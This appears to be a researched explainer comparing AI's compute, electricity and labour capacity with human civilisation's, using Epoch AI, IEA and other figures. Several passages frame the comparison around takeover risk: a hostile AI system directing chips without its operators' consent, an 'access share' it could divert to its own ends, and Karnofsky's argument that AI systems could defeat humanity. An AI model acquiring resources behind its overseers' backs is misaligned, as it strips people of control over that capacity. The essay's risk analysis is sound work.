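# Comparing the resources AI could command with those of human civilisation

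## What is compared and in which units

Comparisons of AI with human civilisation measure the resources that AI systems have, or could acquire, against those that people have. They compare computing power with brains, AI labour with human workers, and the electricity, factories and transport on each side. Forecasters use them to judge how much of the world's production machines could take over, and writers on AI risk use them to judge whether people would stay in charge of that production. The arithmetic is mostly easy, but deciding what to count on each side and in which unit is difficult.

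The computing power of the world's AI chips can be compared with that of the world's human brains in FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second). *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, puts global AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so the whole stock performs about 2 × 10^22. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a person's brain does. At that rate, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s, and all the world's AI chips match the brains of about 20 million people, or 0.25% of humanity.

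Small differences in definition change that answer a lot. One of Carlsmith's four methods, based on neuron signalling, gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Chips also run about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit.

| Precision of the chips | FLOP/s per brain | Brains matched | Share of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 10^15 | 20 million | 0.25% |
| 8-bit | 10^15 | 40 million | 0.5% |
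| 16-bit | 10^13 | 2 billion | 25% |
| 16-bit | 10^17 | 200,000 | 0.0025% |

The lowest and highest results differ by a factor of ten thousand, even though the chips are the same. All four rows also assume that the chips run at their peak speed, which they don't. When Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run, it assumed that chips serving users reach 5% to 30% of peak. At those rates, the first row's figure would be between 1 and 6 million brains instead of 20 million. Carlsmith's figure also covers only hardware, and a computer of that speed would still need software that can do what a brain does.

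### Whose resources, and in what sense they have them

"AI" in these comparisons can mean all AI systems together, one developer's systems, or a single system that acts on its own aims. The figure of 20 million H100s is for all AI systems together, so it is suitable for estimating how much electricity AI uses or how much work it could do across the economy. It is a poor guide to what a hostile system could do, because rival companies own those chips and run many different systems on them.

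The best figures for a single developer are for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.2 million. OpenAI rents nearly all of these chips from cloud providers. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026 and its stock was growing 2.6-fold a year, it had about 13 million in December 2025, and OpenAI's share was about 13%. Dividing by the May figure gives just under 9%, which is too low because it ignores about five months of growth.

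Nobody publishes a comparable figure for one AI system acting on its own aims. Its resources would be whatever it could direct without its operators' consent, which depends on security, how many copies of it are running and whether they cooperate. As an illustration, 1% of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 would be about 17,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a thousandth of the world's stock.

The word "have" needs as much care as the word "AI". Four different quantities go under it:

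- Capacity that exists. Even this is less definite than it sounds, since Epoch AI aims to count chips delivered and ready to install, and some of them are not yet running in a data centre.
- Capacity that a given actor can access, such as the chips OpenAI rents.
- Capacity that could be built by a given date. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, 20 million H100-equivalents would become about 135 million in two years, provided that chip factories, memory makers and power stations all kept up.
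- The physical ceiling. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, enough at 1,000 watts each for some 170 trillion H100-equivalents, or more than eight million times the present stock.

People who seem to disagree about AI's resources are often talking about different items on this list. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates that a fully automated economy using American production methods of 2017 could double its physical output roughly every year. A sceptic may reply that today's chips match a fraction of one percent of humanity's brains. Both can be right, because the sceptic is describing what exists now and Binder is describing what could be built. His figure applies only once AI can do the cognitive work that people do, which he says current systems are not close to doing. The figure also doesn't establish who would control what is built,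 so an argument that humanity would lose control must separately show that an AI system could access that capacity.

### Units of computing, energy and growth

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of them per second. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. A chip's speed depends on precision, which is how many binary digits it uses for each number. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the rule of thumb that halving the precision doubles the speed, so a FLOP/s figure without a stated precision can easily be off by a factor of two or four.

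The H100-equivalent, or H100e, expresses the computing power of a mixture of chips as a number of H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 scores about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, instead uses "total processing performance", which is speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. The H100's marketed value is about 15,800, which corresponds to 988 trillion (about 10^15) operations per second at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits. The two definitions agree for most chips because doubling the number of bits usually halves the speed. The 16-bit figure is more convenient here because it makes one H100e roughly equal to one brain, using Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations per second.

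H100e does not measure memory, which matters more than arithmetic for some work. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, while the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language account of this work, the comparison assumes that the model already holds a text of 262,000 tokens (fragments of words) in memory and processes about 1,000 new ones per request. The result therefore also depends on the size and speed of the memory and on the links between chips. On this measure, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips does the work of eight of its older H200s. However, the index is calculated from specifications, and when Epoch AI checked it with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half of the calculated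 throughput. H100e is still the better unit for total arithmetic, but it misses a good part of the recent growth in the number of agents that could run at once.

A watt measures power, the rate at which something uses energy, and a watt-hour measures an amount of energy. An AI chip that draws 1,000 watts uses 24 kilowatt-hours in a day. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre's total draw is roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and the building also use power. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. At full power for a year, that capacity would use about 16.6 terawatt-hours.

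Primary energy is energy counted as fuel, before conversion losses, while delivered electricity is what reaches the user. A power station that turns half the heat of its gas into electricity burns 2 kilowatt-hours of gas for every kilowatt-hour it sends out. Dividing AI's electricity use by the world's primary energy therefore understates AI's share, because the AI figure leaves out conversion losses that the world figure includes.

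Confusing stocks with flows causes subtler errors. A stock is measured at a moment, like the 20 million H100e, while a flow is measured over a period. For example, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The stock is the sum of past flows, minus whatever has worn out.

Growth rates and doubling times are two ways of stating the same thing. If a quantity grows continuously at rate g a year, it doubles in ln 2 / g years, or about 0.693 / g. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. For a quantity that multiplies by a factor F each year, g is ln F, so 2.5-fold growth means g = 0.916 and a doubling time of 0.76 years, about nine months. A common mistake is to read "2.5-fold" as a 150% increase and use g = 1.5, which gives five and a half months.

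Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total stock of computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Emberson's period includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold by Epoch AI's estimate. If quarterly additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the growth of the stock will settle towards the same rate, and the 2.6-fold growth that Li reports is already close to it. In a five-year forecast, 3.3-fold yearly growth gives a stock four times as large as 2.5-fold growth does.

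### The trouble with dollars, and with adding things up

Money seems the obvious common unit, since everything on both sides has a price, and for now it works fairly well. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* reports that capital spending by Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft equalled 2.3% of US gross domestic product (GDP) over the first nine months of 2026. Not all of that spending was in the United States or on AI, but the figure gives a fair idea of how much of an economy's resources are going into the AI build-out.

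When prices change greatly, measured growth in output depends heavily on which prices are used. For example, an economy might make a million robots at $30,000 each and provide a billion hours of human care at $30 an hour, for $60 billion in all. If it later makes 100 million robots at $300 each, while the care stays the same in hours and price, output has grown about fifty-fold at the old prices but has only doubled at the new ones. The geometric mean of the two, the formula used for official US growth figures, gives ten-fold. All three figures are valid, but they value the extra robots differently, and none of them measures the hundred-fold increase in the number of robots.

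Binder declines to convert his forecast into GDP because an industrial explosion would upend the prices that the conversion needs. He uses the term to mean very fast growth of physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. He adds that military power, employment and material abundance depend on how much gets built, not on what it costs. He also objects to growth models that combine "barristers and bricklayers" into one dollar total of labour.

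His own data are in dollars. They come from input-output tables, the US government's accounts of what every industry buys from every other, and he treats a dollar's worth of steel in 2017 as a fixed quantity of steel. This is reasonable for the rate he calculates, the fastest steady growth rate, because every industry then expands in the same proportion and any set of prices gives the same answer. The difficulty returns in the years of transition, when robot production rises sharply and much else hardly changes.

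Physical units avoid the problem of prices, but tonnes of steel, kilowatt-hours and FLOP/s can't be meaningfully added together. Each task needs resources in particular proportions, and the scarcest input often limits how much can be done. If a company has 2 million chips that need 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and servers, but only one gigawatt of power, it can run 500,000 of them at once, and buying another million wouldn't raise that number. A sound comparison can either keep a separate account for each resource or use a specific task, such as a day of a software engineer's work, and estimate how much of it each side's resources could do.

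### Who makes these comparisons, and how an estimate proceeds

Growth forecasters use these comparisons most. Binder wants to know how fast an automated economy could expand, and Epoch AI estimated the number of OpenAI's digital workers because the case for explosive growth depends on how quickly such a workforce could multiply. Planners of electricity and chip supply need more modest numbers. Epoch AI puts the power capacity of AI data centres at tens of gigawatts in late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. People working on export controls also need such numbers. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e of chips were smuggled into China through 2025, and the median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all China's AI computing power. The comparisons also appear in arguments about loss of human control. Holden Karnofsky, for example, argues that a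 large enough population of AI systems with merely human-level skills could defeat humanity.

An estimate begins with a count of human civilisation's resources, then of AI's chips and electricity. The next step converts the chips into equivalent workers. One equivalent worker is the amount of AI activity that does as much as a full-time person on the tasks the AI can do. Later steps cover growth over time, first in the early years, when AI directs human workers and the first robots, and then at the rate at which automated industry could reproduce itself. Transport and construction delays lower that rate, while energy, materials and heat limit how long it can last. The economic assumptions need a separate test. The access share, which is the fraction of the total that a given AI system could direct to its own ends, comes after these steps because it applies to the quantities they supply. The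 final combination includes the uncertainty in the access share and in each of those quantities.

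## Measuring what human civilisation has

Humanity uses about 19 terawatts (trillion watts) of primary energy, generates 3.7 terawatts of electricity and works about 8 trillion hours a year. Public agencies have counted most of these things for decades, so the human figures are more reliable than the AI figures. Even so, two respected bodies differ by 9% on how much energy the world used in 2025, mostly because they define energy use differently.

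In the table below, energy and electricity come from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), and population is a United Nations projection from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The labour force is calculated from an International Labour Organization (ILO) estimate, reported by UN News (2026), that 186 million unemployed people make up 4.9% of it. Hours are based on the weekly average in *How Much Does the World Work?* (Gethin and Saez, 2026). Manufacturing comes from Macrotrends' *World Manufacturing Output*, which republishes World Bank data. The mass of human-made objects comes from *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham et al., 2020), and produced capital from the World Bank.

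The other rows are round numbers for the mid-2020s, good enough for comparing orders of magnitude. The yearly publications of the US Geological Survey, the UN trade agency UNCTAD and the International Federation of Robotics are better for calculating growth rates.

| Resource | Amount | Year | Stock or flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary energy | 600 exajoules a year (19.0 terawatts) | 2025 | Flow |
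| Electricity generated | 32,200 terawatt-hours a year (3.7 terawatts) | 2025 | Flow |
| People | 8.23 billion | 2025 | Stock |
| Labour force | about 3.8 billion | 2026 | Stock |
| Hours worked | about 8 trillion a year | 2026 | Flow |
| Metabolic power of human bodies | about 0.8 terawatts | 2025 | Flow |
| Part of that used by brains | about 0.16 terawatts | 2025 | Flow |
| Manufacturing value added | $16.4 trillion a year | 2023 | Flow |
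| Steel | about 1.9 billion tonnes a year | mid-2020s | Flow |
| Cement | about 4 billion tonnes a year | mid-2020s | Flow |
| Copper from mines | about 23 million tonnes a year | mid-2020s | Flow |
| Human-made objects | about 1.1 trillion tonnes | 2020 | Stock |
| Motor vehicles | about 1.5 billion | mid-2020s | Stock |
| Industrial robots | about 4.7 million | 2024 | Stock |
| Freight carried by sea | about 120 trillion tonne-kilometres a year | mid-2020s | Flow |
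| Merchant fleet | about 2.4 billion tonnes of carrying capacity | mid-2020s | Stock |
| Produced capital | about $360 trillion | 2018 | Stock |

### From terawatt-hours to watts per person

Energy agencies publish yearly totals, while engineers rate chips and data centres in watts. Dividing a yearly total by the 8,760 hours in a year converts it to average power. The 32,200 terawatt-hours of electricity generated in 2025 come to an average of 3.68 terawatts, or about 447 watts for each of the world's 8.23 billion people.

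A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, the energy in about 2,060 kilocalories of food a day. The world's power stations supply about 450 watts per person, enough to run four and a half bodies. World primary energy use is 600 exajoules a year (one exajoule is about 278 terawatt-hours), which is 19 terawatts, or 2,300 watts per person, the power of 23 bodies.

All human bodies together run on 0.82 terawatts, of which their brains use 0.16 terawatts, at around 20 watts each. This power comes on top of the 19 terawatts, because energy statistics count fuel and electricity but not food. It doesn't measure how much computing those brains do, which needs a separate estimate.

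Watts are also a poor measure of what people contribute to production. A fit person can sustain about 75 watts of physical work through a working day. If every employed person in the world did heavy manual work for 43 hours a week, their muscles would deliver an average of about 0.07 terawatts, less than 2% of the world's electricity. Machines took over most heavy physical work long ago, and employers pay people mainly for skill and judgement.

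### Which energy total to use

Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) gives the International Energy Agency's total for 2025 as 655 exajoules, compared with the Energy Institute's 600. The Energy Institute counts only commercially traded fuels and modern renewables, so it leaves out firewood that families gather for cooking. That probably explains much of the gap. The Energy Institute's figure is better for estimating how much energy a buyer could obtain, while the IEA's is better for describing how people live.

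Electricity figures show a similar gap. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts world consumption in 2025 at 28,600 terawatt-hours, 11% below the Energy Institute's figure. The Energy Institute counts gross generation, which includes electricity that power stations use themselves or that is lost in the grid. Electricity use metered at a data centre should be compared with the IEA's figure.

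Human energy use grows slowly, whichever total one picks. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* reports growth of 1.3% for energy and about 3% for electricity. The increase in electricity was still large in absolute terms, at around 800 terawatt-hours, or a continuous 91 gigawatts. The IEA expects electricity demand to grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027.

These totals also show that dividing AI's electricity use by the world's primary energy makes AI look about five times smaller than it should. If AI used 1,000 terawatt-hours (3.6 exajoules) in a year, that would be 3.1% of the electricity generated in 2025 but only 0.6% of primary energy.

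Conversion losses account for part of the gap. Phil MacDonald, who runs the energy think tank Ember, writes in the Energy Institute's review that the world wastes two-thirds of its energy supply as heat. Accounting methods explain the rest. The Energy Institute counts hydropower as the electricity it generates, but counts nuclear power as about three times its electricity, to allow for the reactor's heat. Hydropower therefore appears as 16 exajoules in 2025 and nuclear as 31, even though hydropower generated 57% more electricity. Under these rules, 1,000 terawatt-hours for AI would be 0.6% of primary energy if it came from dams or solar panels, and 1.8% if it came from reactors. Comparing AI's electricity use with total electricity generation avoids this problem.

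### People and the hours they work

If 186 million unemployed people are 4.9% of the labour force, it totals about 3.8 billion people, of whom 3.6 billion have jobs. Gresser (2023), in *PPI's Trade Fact of the Week*, quotes an ILO total of 3.6 billion for the labour force in 2023, growing by 37 million a year. At that rate it would reach 3.7 billion in 2026, within about 2% of the newer estimate, which gives some idea of the error. Even the world's population is uncertain by about 1%. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects 8.2 billion for July 2026, while the United Nations projects 8.3 billion.

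Gethin and Saez based their estimates on labour force surveys in 160 countries with 97% of the world's population. They found that 59% of people aged 15 and over have jobs, and that workers average 43 hours a week. Over 52 weeks, 3.6 billion workers would therefore work about 8.1 trillion hours. NBER's *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time*, a summary of the same research, gives an average of 24.5 hours a week per adult, or 7.8 trillion hours a year for about 6.1 billion adults. The two totals are close enough for any comparison with AI.

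A worker who puts in 43 of the week's 168 hours is working about a quarter of the time. So of the 3.6 billion people who have jobs, about 920 million are at work at any given moment, averaged over day and night. The number of AI systems running around the clock should be compared with those 920 million, or their total hours with the 8 trillion that people work. Comparing the number of systems with all 3.6 billion workers would understate the AI side almost fourfold, even if each system worked as fast as a person.

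Gethin and Saez's 8 trillion hours include unpaid farm work but leave out the large amount of cooking, cleaning and care for children or elderly relatives that people do at home. By their count, men do about two-thirds of the world's working hours, a share that would surely be lower if housework counted. The omission matters particularly for robots, because the total covers kitchen cleaning done for a cleaning company but not the same work done in a family's own kitchen, and a robot could do either.

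### What people make, move and have accumulated

Manufacturing value added is what factories sell minus what they buy from other firms. A robot maker that sells $10 billion of robots and spends $6 billion on motors, steel and chips adds $4 billion. Without the subtraction, the total would count the same steel twice, once when the steelworks sells it and again as part of the robot. An AI company's revenue is therefore not comparable with the $16.4 trillion in the table until its purchases from other firms are subtracted.

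That figure is in current dollars, so price changes distort it. According to Macrotrends, it rose 18% in 2021 and 0.03% in 2022. Factories recovered from the pandemic in 2021, but prices and exchange rates also changed. Cargoson, a software vendor, gives $16.8 trillion for 2024, with China producing 28% of it. Manufacturing grew 2.9% that year, according to the United Nations' *International Yearbook of Industrial Statistics 2025* (2025). Industry also includes mining and utilities, so it is somewhat larger than manufacturing alone. EFFRA's *Global Industrial Trends and Europe’s Position* (2026), drawing on the UN's industrial statistics, puts all three together at around a fifth of world GDP.

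The physical rows are easier to interpret. The world produces about 230 kilograms of steel and almost 500 kilograms of cement per person each year. The labour force has roughly 800 people for every industrial robot. Most of those robots are arms fixed in place in factories, so they currently add little to the world's supply of general physical labour.

Several rows are stocks, and dividing a flow by a stock does not give a share, even though the result looks like one. For example, the Energy Institute puts the world's grid-scale batteries at 182 gigawatts in 2024 and 302 gigawatts in 2025, an increase of 120 gigawatts. An automated industry that could also build 120 gigawatts a year would match everything humanity added in 2025, but dividing its annual output by the 2025 stock would make it look as if it had 40% of humanity's capacity.

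The same mistake causes a far larger error for things that last. Elhacham and colleagues estimated that people add about 30 billion tonnes a year to the 1.1 trillion tonnes of objects already made, mostly concrete, gravel and other building material. An automated industry making 30 billion tonnes a year would match humanity's yearly production, but would need 37 years to match what people have already built. Someone who divided its yearly output by the accumulated mass would wrongly put its production at under 3% of humanity's.

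The World Bank's figure for produced capital includes houses, roads and even urban land, along with machinery. This makes it a poor guide to how quickly anyone could make robots, though it is a fair measure of wealth.

### How much of it could go to something else

Very little of this capacity is idle. Putting all 186 million unemployed people to work at average hours would add about 5% to the hours worked. Lengthening the average working week from 43 hours to 50 would add 16%. NBER reports that 71% of men and 47% of women have jobs, so raising women's employment to the male rate would increase the number of workers by roughly a fifth. But much of that gain would be illusory, because many of these women already look after children and relatives, and someone would still have to do that work.

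Total hours worked also seem to change little in normal times. Gethin and Saez found that Americans aged 20 to 59, including those without jobs, worked about 30 hours a week in 1900 and work almost exactly the same today. A large new project therefore has to take most of its workers from other work, and some workers can't be spared. Roughly a quarter of the world's workers are in farming, and others keep water, power and hospitals running.

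Energy use in poorer regions gives a rough idea of the minimum people need. Central America's supply in 2025 was 29 gigajoules per person, or about 920 watts, compared with 270 gigajoules in the United States. If everyone lived on the Central American amount, humanity would need about 240 exajoules. That is 40% of the Energy Institute's world total, which leaves 60% for other purposes. I would treat that 60% as an upper limit, because the count omits gathered firewood, colder countries need more heating, and Central Americans also use imported goods that took energy to make elsewhere.

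The resources in the other rows differ in how easily they could be put to another use. All food energy is committed, because people need it to stay alive. New steel, cement and copper are the easiest to redirect, because delaying an office block or a new car threatens nobody's survival. Steel already in a bridge is unavailable unless someone demolishes the bridge. Trucks and ships can switch cargo at short notice, but much of what they carry now is food and fuel.

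Location also matters, because the resources counted in a world total aren't all available everywhere. The Energy Institute cites World Bank data showing that net imports met about 22% of the world's energy consumption in 2023. The IEA reports that when war cut gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, several Asian and European countries switched from gas to coal, and some regions brought in emergency measures to curb energy use. There was plenty of energy elsewhere, but the affected places couldn't get it quickly.

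The best evidence on how much of its income a society can divert comes from the Second World War. In *The Economics of World War II* (1998), the economic historian Mark Harrison compared military spending as a share of national income. This share peaked at about 42% in the United States, 55% in Britain, 61% in the Soviet Union and 70% in Germany. The American share rose from around 2% in 1940 to its peak in about three years. Aircraft and tank production grew much faster than these shares because it started from so little.

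The American figure is the most useful of the four. Germany took goods and labour from the countries it occupied, while Britain and the Soviet Union received American aid, so their shares overstate what they diverted from their own production. The United States was supplying others, but it entered the war with many workers still unemployed after the Depression, so it could raise military output partly by putting them to work. With world unemployment at 4.9%, a similar effort today would have to cut further into what people consume and invest.

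A reasonable planning assumption is therefore that a rich country can divert about 40% of its output for a few years, if its government and most of its people want to. The same share of the world's working hours would be 3.2 trillion hours a year, the work of about 1.4 billion people. That is probably too high, since poorer countries spend a larger share of their output on necessities and no government has authority over every country. The 40% is also a share of output measured in money, so it doesn't necessarily apply to every row of the table. For example, a country could put nearly all its new steel into a project but spare hardly any of its farmers.

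## Measuring AI's chips and electricity

Governments publish no count of AI chips, and most chip companies don't say how many they sell. Analysts therefore estimate the number from revenue. Epoch AI estimates the world stock by dividing each company's revenue from a type of chip by that chip's price.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia is the easiest case because it reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip types using remarks that Nvidia's managers make to investors, and divides each part by an average price. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI lists 541,000 B300 chips (90% interval 461,000 to 638,000) at about $43,000 each, or $23 billion. A B300 performs 2.53 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so these chips count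 as 1.37 million H100e.

Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on Epoch AI's model. Huang said that by October 2025 Nvidia had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These differences partly cancel, and if each Blackwell chip counts as 2.53 H100e, the model's total is about 7% below Huang's.

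Google's chips take more guesswork, because Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom at a price that neither company publishes. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025. Custom chips brought in roughly 65% of that, and Google probably bought about 90% of them, so it spent about $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price from the production cost and Broadcom's profit margin. If a TPU costs $5,000 to make and Broadcom keeps 60% of the price, the price is $5,000 / (1 − 0.6), or $12,500. One research firm put the newest TPU at $8,000, well below Epoch AI's median of $12,000. At that price, the same money would buy 50% more chips.

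Past corrections show how large the errors can be. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a revision in January 2026 raised the estimated computing power of Google's TPUs by 36%. The estimated number of chips rose only 5%. Computing power rose more, mostly because Google had moved to newer models sooner than Epoch AI had assumed. In March, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon published a figure. This lowered the estimated world stock by about 0.7 million H100e, or 4%.

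The total should be more reliable than the figure for any one chip, because Nvidia accounts for over 60% of it and independent errors partly cancel. The errors wouldn't cancel if Epoch AI had overestimated every vendor's prices.

Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that have failed or been switched off. This hardly matters while sales grow quickly. If the stock multiplies by F each year, the share more than n years old is 1/F^n. With F = 2.5, chips over three years old make up 6.4% of the stock, and those over four years old make up 2.6%. The omission would become serious if sales levelled off. With constant sales and a four-year life, half of the chips counted after eight years would no longer be working.

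### How many there are

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e), and the power draw of the chips alone at over 10 gigawatts. It was released on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. In May, Epoch AI put the stock at about 20 million H100e. Both figures describe 2025, so the difference is not growth between January and May. The January data for Nvidia and Google stopped around the end of October, while the May figure covers everything sold up to the end of December.

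Some of those chips were not yet running. About 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Any share of the total therefore depends on which chips are counted. OpenAI had 8.5% of the computing power sold by then, but 11% to 14% of what was running.

The growth rate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 has a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, or doubling times of eight to six months. Over two years, that range compounds to between 7-fold and 17-fold growth. Epoch AI presents the rate as growth in total capacity but fitted it to quarterly sales. The newer rate of 2.5-fold is better for forecasting because it leaves out the surge of 2023. Epoch AI also sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of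 its next generation, Rubin, by July 2026.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the stock in late 2026. If it rose from 16 to 20 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, vendors sold about 4 million in that quarter. With quarterly sales growing 2.5-fold a year, they would have sold about 5, 6 and 8 million in the next three, bringing the total to about 39 million by the end of September 2026 and 49 million by the end of the year. As a partial check, Broadcom's 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter were a quarter of the estimated 8 million sold, close to Google's share of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

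### From chips to electricity

Every AI chip has a thermal design power, which is roughly the most it can draw continuously. It is 700 watts for an H100 and 1,400 watts for a B300, but the B300 needs about 20% less power per H100e. Epoch AI multiplied each chip's rating by the number sold, allowed for the rest of the data centre, and found that all the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including 12 gigawatts for the chips themselves.

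The rest is overhead, such as servers and cooling. To include it, Epoch AI multiplied the chips' power by 2.5, based on a data centre with Nvidia's GB200 servers, rather than by roughly two as in its chip database. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that less than half of an AI data centre's power goes to the chips, which supports a factor above two. The Decoder reported the 10-gigawatt figure without mentioning that it excludes this overhead, so a reader would think AI needs less than half the power it does.

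Thirty gigawatts is also a maximum, reached only if every chip is installed and running at full power. Chips draw less when idle. The calculation below assumes an average load of 60%, which is its least certain factor.

| Step | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power of chips sold by the end of 2025 | | 12 gigawatts |
| Add servers, networks and cooling | × 2.5 | 30 gigawatts |
| Leave out chips not yet installed | × 0.8 | 24 gigawatts |
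| Allow for average load | × 0.6 | 14.4 gigawatts |
| Run for a year | × 8,760 hours | 126 terawatt-hours |

The result is a yearly rate as of the end of 2025, when AI had more chips than earlier in the year. If its power capacity grew 2.5-fold during 2025, its average capacity was about two-thirds of the year-end level, and AI used about 83 terawatt-hours that year.

The IEA puts the electricity use of all data centres, including those that store files and stream video, at 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and 485 in 2025. AI chips and their supporting equipment therefore used about a sixth of the 2025 total. All data centres used 1.7% of the world's 28,600 terawatt-hours, and AI used 0.3%.

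The IEA's figures also help test the assumed load. At 60% load, AI's electricity use would have risen by about 50 terawatt-hours between 2024 and 2025, less than the 70 terawatt-hour rise for all data centres. At full load, it would have risen by about 83 terawatt-hours, so use by other data centres would have had to fall. That is unlikely, so the average load was probably below about 85%.

Ostrovsky reports that the power needs of data centres have roughly doubled every year. If AI's electricity use doubled during 2026, it would reach a rate of about 250 terawatt-hours a year by December, or 0.9% of the world's 2025 electricity consumption.

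### What a count of H100e leaves out

Some chips speed up more than others when they use fewer bits, so their ranking depends on the number format. Google's older TPU v4 runs no faster at 8 bits than at 16, while the H100 doubles its speed. A TPU v4 counts as 0.14 H100e at 8 bits, but it would be 0.28 at 16. Newer chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 can't, and H100e doesn't count this ability.

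Memory causes a larger error. A language model produces text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the model's weights, the numbers set during training, from memory. A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can produce about 48 tokens a second for a single user. Each token needs about 140 billion operations, so the chip performs about 6.7 trillion operations a second, or 0.3% of its 8-bit peak.

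Serving many users at once raises a chip's output, because each reading of the weights then produces a token for every user. But each user's conversation takes up memory, which limits how many users the chip can serve at once. Nvidia's H200 does the same arithmetic as the H100, so the two count equally in H100e, but the H200 has faster memory and more of it (141 gigabytes instead of 80). *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, from the venture capital firm Wing, reports that the H200 delivers up to 1.9 times as much output on a model of this size. Even half of that best-case gain would be too large to ignore in an estimate of how many AI workers could run.

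An estimate of the total arithmetic AI chips perform also has to allow for utilisation, the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. AI 2027 assumes 40% for training, and chips that serve users often reach less. Suppose half of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 were training models at 40% and half were serving users at 15%. Average utilisation would be 27.5%, and the chips would together perform 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. All the chips sold by then had a combined peak speed of 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, so using that figure would overstate the total more than fourfold.

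Utilisation and peak speed must refer to the same numerical precision. A 16-bit training run at 40% of a chip's 16-bit peak reaches only 20% of its 8-bit peak, though it does the same work. Utilisation is also a poor guide to electricity use, because a chip waiting for data from memory still draws much of its rated power.

### What could slow growth before 2030

AI 2027, published in April 2025, split the growth of computing power into better chips, at 1.35-fold a year, and more chips, at 1.65-fold. It forecast that two late stages of production would limit the number of chips. One is advanced packaging, which joins the processor closely to its memory and which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates. The other is high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips, for which SK Hynix of South Korea is the main supplier. Capacity for both had grown about 2.5-fold in 2024, but the companies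 expected it to grow only about 1.6-fold a year from then on.

Growth has been somewhat faster than AI 2027 predicted. If chips improved by the expected 1.35-fold a year, the 2.5-fold growth in sales since 2024 means production grew about 1.85-fold. Packaging and memory may still be limiting sales, but at a higher level than predicted.

Lithography machines, which print the circuits on silicon wafers, matter more towards the end of the decade. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chips require, and it delivers only a few dozen a year. Until now, AI chip production could grow by taking factory capacity from phones and laptops. AI 2027 estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023 and would need no more than about 40% by 2027. From 40%, taking every remaining wafer would increase production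 only another 2.5-fold. If AI chip production grows 1.65-fold a year and the factories expand 15% a year, AI chips would need all of the capacity after about two and a half years, in the middle of 2030. Production would probably reach its limit sooner, since phone makers would bid to keep their share. AI 2027 expected growth in chip numbers to fall to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027.

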